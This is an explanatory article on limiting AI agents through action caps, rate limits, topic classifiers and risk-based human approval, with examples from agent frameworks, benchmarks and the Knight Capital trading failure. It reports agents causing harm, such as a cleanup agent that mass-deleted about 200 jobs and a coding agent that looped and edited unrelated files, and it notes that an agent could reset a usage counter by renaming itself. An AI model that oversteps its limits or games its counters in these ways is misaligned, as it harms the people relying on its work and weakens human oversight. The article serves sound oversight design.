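# Limiting AI agents by number of actions or by topic and domain risk

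## What can be limited when an AI agent acts without human review?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal over several steps. Given a complaint about a broken kettle, a chatbot replies with text, while an agent can find the order, refund the money and write to the customer. Organisations use agents for customer service, software development and office administration, and a single request can set off dozens of actions. Having people check every action in advance would remove most of the speed that makes agents useful, so organisations set limits beforehand. They cap the number of actions, keep the agent off certain topics, or require a person's approval where the possible harm is serious.

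### How an agent works

Suppose a retailer runs a support agent with four tools, which look up orders, message customers, issue refunds and delete customer accounts. The agent uses a large language model, which only produces text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the retailer's agent would work the same way. The software sends the model the customer's message, instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as the order look-up. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives an answer without a tool request. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before then.

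An action is one such tool call, whether it looks up an order or issues a refund. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) uses the word only for tools that change something and classes look-ups separately as "data" tools. The broader sense suits a discussion of limits better, because a look-up can expose a customer's private details and a stuck agent may repeat the same look-up for hours.

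Actions also differ from "turns", the unit that many settings count. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, gives the example of a request to fix failing software tests. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. Anthropic counts each pass through the loop as one turn, so this work takes four turns but contains five actions. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final answer, which makes the same work a single turn.

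The retailer's agent is hypothetical but realistic. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests agents on simulated customer service, includes a written policy for a retail agent. The agent must verify the customer's identity, may help only one customer per conversation, and should transfer the customer to a human if and only if the request falls outside what it can do. Before a consequential change, such as a cancellation or a return, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. *τ-Voice* (2026), which tests agents that speak with customers, has nearly the same policy but requires confirmation for any action that updates the database.

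The customer gives that confirmation. This guards against misunderstandings, but a customer has little reason to turn down a refund that the retailer does not owe. Human review means that a person checks an action, normally before it takes effect, so it is only as useful as the reviewer's knowledge and interest in the outcome allow. To protect the retailer from losses, the reviewer has to be an employee. An approval gate is the point where the agent must stop until a person or an automatic reviewer allows the action.

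According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex sequences of actions. Its companion report on agents describes less strict arrangements, in which a person watches the agent live, checks actions in batches, or oversees it with the help of another AI system. It also describes how OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 browser agent, combined several approaches. Operator asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

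### What an agent can do, and how far it decides alone

An agent's action space is the set of actions that its tools and permissions make possible. The retailer's agent can delete an account because it has a tool for that. If the retailer removes the tool, and no other tool can access the account records, then neither a mistake by the model nor a manipulative customer can cause the agent to delete an account. Permissions can also limit how a tool is used, for example by restricting the refund tool to orders below a set value.

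The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers which systems an agent's tools can reach and whether they can only read or also write. Their reach can range from a sealed test environment, through the organisation's own systems, to outside services. A list of tools reveals very little about the action space of agents that operate a whole computer and browser, because these agents can do whatever a person could do at the same screen.

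Autonomy is how far an agent decides and acts without a person's involvement. IMDA says it depends on the agent's instructions and the amount of human involvement. An agent that must follow a fixed refund procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgement, even if nobody watches either.

How much an agent can do and how much autonomy it has can vary separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives an example. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do very little, even if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback can do far more, with less autonomy. IMDA draws a similar contrast between two versions of a software-engineering agent. One can freely search and read any file but cannot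 write to any. The other can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or according to a fixed procedure.

Confusing an agent's action space with its autonomy leads to configuration errors. In Anthropic's kit, a developer can block tools by putting them on a "disallowed" list. An "allowed" list lets the listed tools run without an approval prompt, but unlisted tools stay available under whatever approval rules apply. A developer who writes an "allowed" list to shrink the action space therefore leaves it unchanged and increases the agent's autonomy. Blocking a call also does not end the run. Anthropic notes that the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

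Sources disagree about how independent autonomy and action space are. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) accept two axes, replacing action space with "agency", which includes the information an agent can access. But they argue that anyone deploying an agent in a regulated setting has to set the two together. A more autonomous agent leaves people fewer chances to correct its errors, they reason, so its agency has to shrink to what the model can handle reliably on its own. They consider it viable for an agent to scan new legislation and post briefings without approval for each one, while a supervisor reads the output and watches for exceptions, because the agent cannot alter any official record. They also consider a powerful agent viable if a human triggers each step. An agent that files contracts from start to finish without sign-off is, in their view, the hardest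 to deploy. Safin and Balta illustrate the trade-off with a sketch but do not measure it, so they give no guidance on how much agency to give up for a given gain in autonomy. Their argument is still plausible and broadly consistent with the Knight essay, since designers can set each quantity separately even if many of the combinations are unwise.

Capability is often confused with both. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ExxonMobil, compares an agent to an employee who could do a task unaided but must still seek approval first. It describes a data-engineering agent in use at the company that scored high on capability but was deliberately held to a lower level of permitted autonomy. On this view, a better model makes more autonomy feasible but does not justify it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*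 (2026) makes a related distinction in a technical specification, under which an agent may be permitted to take part in an action but still be restricted in how independently it proceeds. At one level, a consequential action needs human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation, and at the next, the agent may execute it alone within bounded authority.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang divide autonomy into five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user. They argue that autonomy is a design decision by working through one research task at every level with the same model and tools. The last column below applies their roles to the retailer's agent, with a support employee as the user.

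| User's role | Division of work | User's means of control | The retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Full control of the workflow | The employee handles the complaint and has the agent find the order |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time | The agent drafts the reply while the employee works out the refund |
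| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback, pauses the agent, requests changes | The agent plans a remedy and asks the employee what would suit this customer |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves, rejects, supplies missing credentials | The agent settles the complaint but waits for a yes before the refund |
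| Observer | The agent plans and acts throughout | Reads the logs; has an emergency off-switch | The agent settles everything, account deletions included |

Treating an employee as the user departs slightly from the essay, where the user is whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. In a shop, that is the customer. The five roles fit a worker with an assistant better than a business whose agent serves the public.

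Later frameworks still use the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses all five to measure autonomy, and IMDA cites the essay for a four-level scale of human involvement that has no separate level for the consultant. Zheng and colleagues find the roles clear but object that the essay offers no procedure for assessing an agent's capabilities or reasoning about the consequences of a given level.

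The objection is strongest at the approver level, where human review depends on which actions count as "consequential". Feng, McDonald and Zhang themselves list this as an open question, since an agent may not reliably recognise such actions. They also ask how to keep approvers from approving everything without scrutiny. Someone still has to decide which actions and subjects require a person to step in, and after how many actions a person should do so regardless.

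### Three kinds of limit

An action-count limit caps how many actions an agent may take in a run or a period before it must stop. For example, the retailer's agent might hand a conversation to an employee after twenty actions. A topic restriction keeps an agent from handling requests or content on specified subjects. The agent might decline to discuss whether a food supplement is safe to take with a prescription drug. Under review by risk, whether a person reviews an action depends on the harm it could do in its domain, the area of life or business it affects. The agent might look up orders freely but wait for an employee's review before deleting an account.

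Each of these limits covers something different: how much the agent does, what topics it handles, or what would happen if it were wrong. An agent that cannot find an order might search for it again and again. Each search is harmless and on topic, so only a cap on actions would end the run. The supplement question takes one message to answer, and a wrong answer could hurt somebody. A rule that treats messages as low-risk would allow the answer, so only the topic restriction would stop it. Deleting the wrong customer's account is a single action on an ordinary support topic, so only review by risk would prevent it.

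Action caps, risk-based review and topic restrictions limit different parts of an agent's behavior. A cap limits how long the agent can keep acting before control returns to a person or the run ends, but it does not change which actions are available. Risk-based review reduces the agent's autonomy only for selected actions. A topic restriction narrows the requests the agent accepts but does not remove any of its tools, so an agent that is not allowed to discuss medicines can still issue refunds for them.

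OpenAI's guide names two triggers that typically call for human intervention, one based on counting and the other on risk. The first is "exceeding failure thresholds". The guide advises developers to "set limits on agent retries or actions" and hand over to a person once the agent passes them, for example when it still fails to understand what a customer wants after multiple attempts. The second is "high-risk actions", which "are sensitive, irreversible, or have high stakes", such as cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments.

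A failure threshold depends on the history of the run. A long or repetitive run is often a sign that the agent is lost, but it doesn't show what the next action would do. The high-risk trigger depends only on the proposed action, so it applies even to the first action of a run with no failures. For the retailer, a tenth failed search would set off the failure threshold, and a large refund would set off the high-risk trigger even if the agent had understood the customer immediately.

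Elsewhere, the guide covers topic limits under "guardrails", or automatic checks. One of these is a relevance classifier, a model that flags off-topic queries, such as a customer asking a support agent how tall the Empire State Building is. In the guide's diagram, a message that fails these checks gets a reply that the system cannot process it, and no person takes over. The guide also recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, so that a high rating can pause the agent for a further check or bring in a person.

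OpenAI says human oversight of high-risk actions should last until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. This is reasonable for refunds, where a record of good decisions is some evidence about the next one and the retailer can absorb an occasional error. The argument is weaker for account deletion, because a long run of correct deletions makes a mistake less likely but does not help restore an account deleted by mistake. Safin and Balta point out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action itself and how practical it is to reverse, regardless of who authorised it.

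## How do limits on the number of actions work?

An action-count limit needs a counter, a maximum, and a rule for what happens when the count reaches that maximum. The counter may cover one run, one failing step, or a period of time. At the limit, the agent may stop for good, wait, or hand the work to a person. Two products with a limit of 25 can allow very different amounts of work because they count different things.

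### Caps, pauses, retries and refilling limits

The simplest version is a cap per run. Visual Studio Code's *AI settings reference* gives a default of 25 requests for the agent in Microsoft's code editor. Two frameworks for building agents also have default caps. LangGraph's is 25 steps, according to LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, and Koog's is 50 iterations, according to its *maxAgentIterations*. These settings mainly protect against a program getting stuck. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* describes the limit as a guard against infinite loops and shows developers who need more steps how to raise it, using 1,000 as an example.

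Frameworks differ in what they do when an agent reaches the cap. LangGraph raises an error, which ends the run unless the developer has written code to handle it. OpenAI's kit for building agents, the Agents SDK, also raises an error by default, but OpenAI's *Running agents* shows how a developer can return a prepared answer instead, such as a message that the agent could not finish and needs a narrower request. An abrupt stop can lose work. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer reports being unable to retrieve either the final output or the last tool result, although the agent seemed to have completed part of the job. Worse, a retailer's support agent could cancel an order and reach the cap before refunding it, leaving the customer with neither the goods nor the money. The employee who takes over would then need a record of exactly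 where the agent stopped.

Pausing the agent at the limit avoids some of these problems. Auto-GPT, an open-source agent that became popular in 2023, asked its user to approve each command, but the user could also approve the next N commands at once by typing "y -N". The coding tool Cursor later let its agent run without approval by default, pausing it after 25 tool calls until the user resumed it. The Cursor forum page *Default stop the agent after 10 tool calls* links to a thread asking for a higher limit, which had 72 replies by August 2025, and to another whose author wanted to skip the stop even at extra cost. A pause only helps if the user checks what the agent has done before resuming it, and users who want to remove the pause probably won't check.

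A retry cap limits the number of failed attempts. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, a training unit on GitHub's coding agent, includes a script that runs an agent task up to three times, waiting five seconds after each failure. The script repeats the whole task, so with a cap of 25 requests per attempt, three attempts could use 75. It could also repeat side effects, such as a refund that went through just before the first attempt crashed. The script ends normally even after a third failure, so the workflow would report success. Microsoft separately recommends notifying a person when an agent cannot complete a task, and a retry cap needs that step to be useful. Some caps, such as the one in Anthropic's Claude Code, count refused actions instead.

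Under a rate limit, an agent's allowance of actions refills over time. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026), a talk by an engineer at Anthropic, gives an example of why this is useful. An agent was cleaning up computing jobs that it took to be unused. Part of its selection came out empty, which removed the filter, and the agent deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. It was using Malhotra's credentials, which permitted the deletions. Afterwards, a neighbouring team capped deletions at a fixed number per hour for each kind of resource and each section of the cluster. The agent needs no approval for deletions below the cap. Above it, the system rejects deletions until the allowance refills. The emergency override does not work inside an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person.

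Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the cleanup after a few tens of jobs, which would have greatly reduced the damage but not prevented it. Rate limits also do little against slow failures, since ten wrong deletions an hour add up to 240 a day. Malhotra therefore pairs them with alarms on unusual totals. One of his team's agents opened a separate investigation for every failed test job. Each one looked reasonable, but the hourly count showed that dozens came from a single infrastructure fault.

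### How risk grows with the number of actions

Suppose each action has the same probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent. The chance that *n* actions all go right is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To keep that chance at or below *r*, a run may contain at most ln(1 − *r*) / ln(1 − *p*) actions, rounded down.

| Error rate per action | Chance of an error in 20 actions | Chance of an error in 100 actions | Longest run with a chance below 10% |
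|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 105 actions |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 10 actions |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | 2 actions |

An agent with a 1% error rate per step would have a 22% chance of making at least one mistake in a run that used the full default of 25 steps. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the mistakes are, but this calculation counts a misread order number and a wrongly deleted account equally.

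A cap also does not reduce the total number of errors if the agent still does the same work. Ten runs of ten actions have the same 63% chance of containing at least one error as one run of a hundred. Stopping after ten actions gives someone a chance to find an error before the agent builds on it, so the benefit depends on someone checking at the stop. Estimating *p*, the error rate per action, also requires checking. Even 300 reviewed actions without an error show only, with about 95% confidence, that *p* is below 1%.

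### Are an agent's errors independent?

The best-known evidence for something like the formula comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). Ord used results from METR, a research organisation that tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and measured how long each task took a human. The success rates roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for every minute a human would need. If this pattern holds, each agent would have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length would square the probability of success.

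Under the model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times its half-life. METR estimated these at 15 minutes and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers within the noise. For 99% success, the length should be about a seventieth of the half-life, so an agent with even odds on an hour-long task would be that reliable only on tasks of under a minute. Ord read the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. However, task length here is measured in human minutes rather than agent actions, so the result supports the shape of the formula but doesn't provide a value for *p*.

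Ord has since changed his mind. After newer analyses fitted more flexible curves, he concluded in 2026 that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). If so, the hundredth action would be safer than the first, and a tight cap would stop runs just as they became more reliable.

Zhao shows that the success curves cannot establish this. If half of all tasks were easy and half were hard, and each half had its own constant failure rate, nearly all the successes among long tasks would come from the easy half. The average curve would then flatten as if agents became safer over time, even though the failure rate did not fall on any single task. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that curves of the type METR fits, if they fall gradually enough, are compatible with a failure rate that declines,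 stays constant or rises within each task.

Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that METR's repeated runs of the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, against about 60% if the runs were independent. Three independent attempts with a 50% chance each would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time, but if the task is beyond the agent, the third attempt is about as unlikely to succeed as the first. A low retry cap followed by a handover therefore loses fewer successes than it would if attempts were independent.

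Zhao also ran four preregistered experiments in which two open reasoning models did the same generated task at two lengths. Each time, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. The task was artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real work, but the result is a good reason not to treat *p* as a fixed property of an agent. An agent with a 1% error rate on short jobs may have a higher rate on long ones.

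Errors can also cause further errors. *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2025), a study of coding agents from ByteDance, describes an agent that misread an error message while fixing a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. It rewrote the same piece of code dozens of times, introduced new faults, tried to repair those, and began modifying unrelated files. After 82 turns it submitted a wrong fix. The same model with a cap on its turns fixed the bug in 35. Gao and Peng chose this case as an illustration, and with only one run of each kind, the capped agent may just have been luckier in its first diagnosis. It is still plausible that errors compound this way, because each request to the model contains the history of the failed attempts.

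This kind of clustering changes how many runs contain an error. Suppose one run in a hundred goes wrong at the first action and stays wrong, while the other 99 are flawless. The average error rate is still 1% per action, but only 1% of hundred-action runs contain an error, instead of the 63% expected if errors were independent. A cap of ten actions would cut the errors in the bad run from a hundred to ten. The case for a cap is therefore stronger for limiting how far a bad run goes than for preventing the first mistake, which can happen on the first action.

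### What counts as one action?

Many limits count something other than tool calls. In the forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a LangChain user, nirgi, asked why a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had stayed under a limit of 50. Another member explained that LangGraph counts rounds of processing, or steps. If the model requests four tools at once, they run in parallel and count as one step. Hooks, which are extra code that a developer attaches to the loop, can also count as steps. With a limit of 50, a plain agent gets 25 passes through the loop, but adding one hook at the start of the run and one before each model call reduces that to 16. A team that adds logging this way could unknowingly cut the maximum number of passes by about a third.

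TanStack's *maxIterations*, a setting in a web development toolkit, caps model turns, and its reference recommends a separate check to limit tool calls. The forum answer to nirgi similarly suggests capping model calls and tool calls at what the product needs, and keeping the framework's own limit well above those caps as a last defence against runaway loops.

Even an exact count of tool calls is a poor measure of their effects, because one call can run a script that changes a thousand records. *Infinite recursion protection* shows the same problem in ordinary software. Bubble, a tool for building apps without code, limits chains of workflows that trigger one another to a default depth of 10. But a single workflow that schedules a list of 1,000 others stays within the limit, because all 1,000 have a depth of one. In Malhotra's example, deleting the jobs with a filter that matched everything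 may have taken only one command, so a cap on tool calls might never have triggered. The later fix worked on the cluster's side, where the system could count the deletions themselves.

Another weakness is that a read counts the same as a deletion. If the retailer caps its support agent at twenty actions, the agent can use them all up on a difficult search for an order, yet it is also allowed to delete twenty accounts. The obvious remedy is to count the two separately, with a generous limit for look-ups and a small one for deletions. Malhotra's team also varies the limit by place, so that an agent can delete more in its own area than in a shared one. Another option is a single limit in which riskier actions count for more.

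A cap on each agent does not limit a group's total actions if agents can start other agents. Visual Studio Code has a setting, off by default, that lets agents started by another agent start agents of their own, up to five levels deep. Suppose each agent may take 25 actions and uses five of them to start others. The first agent and its five helpers can take 150 actions, and one more level raises the total to 775. A shared counter solves this only if the system can identify which agents belong together. Malhotra warns that an agent which reports its own identity can reset its count by changing its name. His team's agents therefore send every outside request through a proxy, a program that attaches an identity the agent cannot edit. Any jobs the agent starts inherit that identity.

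Two automated processes could also keep triggering each other while each stays under its own cap. On GitHub, most actions that an agent performs with the standard workflow token do not start further workflows, which Microsoft describes as a protection against unintended loops. Other kinds of credentials lack that protection, so such loops are possible when agents use them.

Teams can also count changes, time or money.

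| Unit | What it limits well | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | An agent that repeats itself or wanders | One script with a thousand effects; a single harmful action |
| Changes | Mass deletion or editing, however few commands it takes | Leaks of private data through reads; one serious change |
| Time | Runs that hang or drift for hours | Damage at machine speed |
| Money | Running costs, or the total the agent pays out | Harm without a price, such as a deleted file |

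Teams should distinguish the cost of running an agent from the money it spends or gives away, such as the retailer's refunds. The number of turns is a fairly good substitute for running cost. *TurnCost* (2026) found that it explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a coding run's cost, while the size of tool results explained only 4%. Strands Agents, another framework, lets developers cap tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, but it checks the total only between turns, so one very long response can overshoot the budget. For money the agent gives away, a daily cap on total refunds would catch a hundred small wrong refunds that neither a limit on individual refunds nor a token budget would stop.

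### What caps cost in finished work

The most direct measurements come from Gao and Peng, who ran one agent with three models from 2025 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. They first let the agent decide when it was done, then capped its turns at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentile of the number each model had used without a cap. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the caps were 44, 52 and about 64 turns. After each step, the agent received a reminder of how many turns remained.

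Gao and Peng estimated the effect of a silent cap from the uncapped runs, by counting solved tasks as failures if they had needed more turns than the cap allowed. This is fair because an agent that does not know about a cap behaves as if there were none until the software cuts it off. The table gives the share of tasks solved with reminders, with the share solved under a silent cap in brackets.

| Cap on turns | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
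|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 63% | 62% |
| 75th percentile | 71% (63%) | 65% (54%) | 57% (54%) |
| 50th percentile | 63% (46%) | 52% (39%) | 57% (40%) |
| 25th percentile | 60% (24%) | 26% (20%) | 49% (24%) |

The loosest cap cut costs by 24% for Claude, 68% for Gemini and 38% for GPT, and Gao and Peng recommend it as the best compromise. They suggest that mild pressure improved Gemini's work, but chance could easily produce its gain of two tasks out of a hundred. Reminders of how many turns were left had a much larger effect. At the tightest cap, Claude solved 60 tasks with them and would have solved 24 without them.

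Tight caps mostly didn't lead agents to submit more bad work, which matters for safety. Claude submitted 25 wrong fixes without a cap and 24 at the tightest cap, where another 16 runs ended with no fix. Gemini and GPT submitted fewer wrong fixes at the tightest cap than without one. Tight caps mainly left tasks unfinished. This does little harm when the agent works on an isolated copy of the code, but it can do more when a support agent stops halfway through a cancellation.

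Gao and Peng also tried starting with a lower cap and granting one automatic extension if the agent ran out of turns. Claude, for example, got 44 turns and then 8 more. Compared with granting the full allowance at once, this changed solve rates by at most three percentage points and cut costs by 6% to 24%. A team could also add a short human review when the agent reaches the first cap.

These results make a default of 25 look low for serious coding work. If one request corresponds to one turn, that limit would have interrupted more than three-quarters of the uncapped runs by Claude and GPT. Because models and tasks change quickly, the percentile method is more useful than any particular number, but it requires a record of uncapped, or at least loosely capped, runs.

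Later work adds some detail but does not repeat the experiment. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) penalised a model for some of its turns during training rather than capping them. Penalising more turns generally saved tokens but lowered the share of problems solved. Penalising the turns in which the model's output was most predictable gave better results than penalising turns at random, which suggests that some turns can be removed with little loss. A cap on the total number of turns does not distinguish these turns from the rest. *TurnCost* treats it as an open question whether agents can drop redundant turns without losing task success.

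An agent may never reach a high cap. *AgentGA* (2026) allowed a single agent about 180 scored experiments in each of 16 coding competitions. In 14 of them, the agent stopped by itself before using 90% of its allowance, after a median of 22.5 experiments. In 11 of those 14, the best score came in the last fifth of the experiments it ran, so it may well have quit while still improving. Relaunching agents from a fresh start, and asking each for only three new experiments, raised the median total to 240.5. For long work, many short runs can achieve more than one long run with a high cap, and they provide more natural places to check.

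### Throttles in algorithmic trading

Trading firms had to limit fast automated actions long before AI agents existed. In the EU, Article 15 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (RTS 6) requires investment firms to have throttles that control how many times an algorithmic trading strategy has been applied. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch off automatically until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The regulation does not specify the number, so each firm has to choose its own.

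Besides the throttle, Article 15 requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange, including changes and cancellations. The drafters evidently did not expect one kind of limit to be enough. A firm may submit an order that these controls have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk management function has verified the order and a designated individual has authorised it.

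A failure of controls at Knight Capital, an American broker, shows what limits on the number of actions are meant to prevent. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reports that in July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. On the morning of 1 August, that server began using old code that Knight had abandoned in 2003. The router was supposed to split each customer order into smaller ones and stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but the old code kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executions covering more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million, and the SEC (2013) also announced a $12 million penalty.

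Each of the small orders could have been a legitimate part of filling a customer's request, but the harm came from sending millions of them. The old code originally had the right counter, which tracked how many shares it had traded for each order, but in 2005 Knight moved that function elsewhere in the software and did not retest the remaining code. Another part of the system detected that the orders were complete but did not send that information to the router.

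Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexpected shares, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions grew to about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short. Senior staff saw them accumulating on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when volumes were high. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

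A throttle like the one in RTS 6 would probably have greatly reduced the loss, provided it counted executions where orders left the router. It would also have given staff time to think. While the router kept sending orders, Knight's technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too.

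## How do topic restrictions work?

A topic is what a request or text is about, while a domain is the area where an action has its effect. A request to refund a broken kettle is on topic for a retailer's agent, but the retailer loses money if the agent refunds the wrong order or adds a zero to the amount. A question about the height of the Empire State Building is off topic but harmless to answer. Laws that single out high-risk areas, such as hiring or credit, are based on domain. One practical advantage of restricting by topic is that software can often tell what a message is about before the agent acts.

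### Instructions and classifiers

The easiest restriction to add is a sentence in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, such as "only help with orders and returns". The agent's own model then has to apply it. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, would accept requests that fitted an assigned purpose and refuse the rest. The best, a model from Mistral, scored about 80%, and Llama-3 scored 24%. Adding prompts that referred the models back to the user's query or to the system prompt substantially improved refusals.

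Newer models follow instructions more reliably. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra withstood 99.99% of automated attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions. The figure covers deliberate attacks, so it doesn't show how often the model would stay on topic when a customer innocently asks a shop's agent for help with homework.

A topic classifier is a separate model that reads the text, and ordinary software blocks whatever it flags. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers one in Bedrock, its service for building AI applications. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives the example of a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice and cryptocurrencies. The filter compares the user's prompts and the model's responses with each denied topic. Under AWS's *GuardrailTopic*, a developer defines the topic in at most 200 characters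 and can add example prompts. The retailer would therefore have a sentence or two to distinguish advice about food supplements from complaints about their late delivery.

A list of denied topics covers only the subjects somebody thought of. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, instead count anything irrelevant to the scope in the system prompt as off topic. They wanted a classifier that would work before launch, when a team has no real messages to learn from. They had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user prompts, half of them on topic, and trained two small models on some of these. On examples held back for testing, 99% of the prompts the better model flagged were off topic (its precision), and it flagged 99% of all off-topic prompts (its recall). Telling GPT-4o to refuse off-topic questions gave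 94% precision and 97% recall.

GPT-4o's result looks far better than any in *OffTopicEval*, but the two tests used different models, and the off-topic requests may have been easier in the test by Chua and colleagues, where one example is a user asking a healthcare policy chatbot for Python code. The classifiers did less well on prompts from other sources. On three collections of harmful prompts, each paired with a random system prompt, the model that had scored 99% on the synthetic data caught 74% to 83%. The other model, which had scored slightly lower on the synthetic data, caught 86% to 99%. A team that chose between them on synthetic data alone would have picked the one that missed more harmful prompts.

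This method requires an agent with a well-defined job. If the system prompt lets the agent chat about anything, almost nothing is off topic, and the developer has to list denied subjects instead.

### What a classifier's errors add up to

Suppose the retailer's agent receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are off limits. The classifier catches 95% of those, so it flags 190 and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,800 requests, which is 294. In total it flags 484 requests, and only 39% of them are off limits.

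In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are off limits, *t* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of permitted requests that it wrongly flags, then

precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The same classifier therefore has much higher precision where off-limits requests are common. If 2,000 of the 10,000 requests were off limits, it would flag 1,900 of them and 240 allowed requests, for a precision of 89%.

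A topic classifier's published precision applies only to data with a similar share of off-topic prompts. Chua and colleagues used data in which about half the prompts were off topic. With precision and recall both at 99%, their classifier must have wrongly flagged about 1% of the on-topic prompts. At the same error rates, about a third of its flags would be wrong at a retailer where 2% of requests are off topic.

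The effect of the errors depends on what happens after a flag. If the agent refuses all 484 flagged requests, it turns away 294 customers with legitimate questions. If an employee instead spends two minutes checking each one, the checks take about 16 hours.

If a classifier gives a probability, the team can choose how high it must be before a request is flagged. Suppose a higher threshold cuts wrong flags from 3% to 1% but lowers the share caught from 95% to 85%. The retailer would then have 196 fewer wrong flags and 20 more misses. The higher threshold is better if a miss does less than about ten times as much harm as a wrong flag, which is probably true for homework questions. The lower threshold is better for questions about taking a supplement with a prescription drug, where a wrong answer could injure someone.

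Errors may also cluster in certain subjects. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) measured the false positive rates of three language models used as moderators on each of several topics. The retailer could break down its 294 wrong flags the same way. If most of them came from people who had ordered vitamins, the agent would hardly work for those customers, despite the 3% average.

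### Giving each subject its own tools

A team can also send each subject to a separate sub-agent that has only the tools for that subject. Salesforce does this in Agentforce, its platform for building agents. Kharrat and van Leuken, who manage the product, describe a sub-agent as a job to do, with a description, instructions and a set of actions. Salesforce called sub-agents "topics" until April 2026, when it renamed them "subagents" without changing how they work.

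For every new message, a language model called the agent router compares the conversation with the description of each subagent and picks one. The software then sends that subagent's instructions and available actions to the reasoning model. If no subagent fits, the message goes to a hidden "Off Topic" subagent, which has no actions, so the agent can only write a reply.

The retailer could put the order look-up and refund tools in one subagent and account deletion in another. A customer asking about a late parcel could not then get an account deleted unless the router moved the conversation to the account subagent. The router might do this by mistake, since it picks a subagent again for each message. Salesforce also lets developers write fixed rules, such as an identity check that the agent must run whatever the customer types. The retailer could place one before the deletion tool.

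Routing of this kind groups actions by meaning rather than by possible harm. Kharrat and van Leuken recommend it mainly because a model is less likely to choose the wrong action from a small, coherent set. In their example of a customer service agent, one subagent can both start a return and check whether a product is in stock. The two actions concern much the same subject, but the stock check only reads data.

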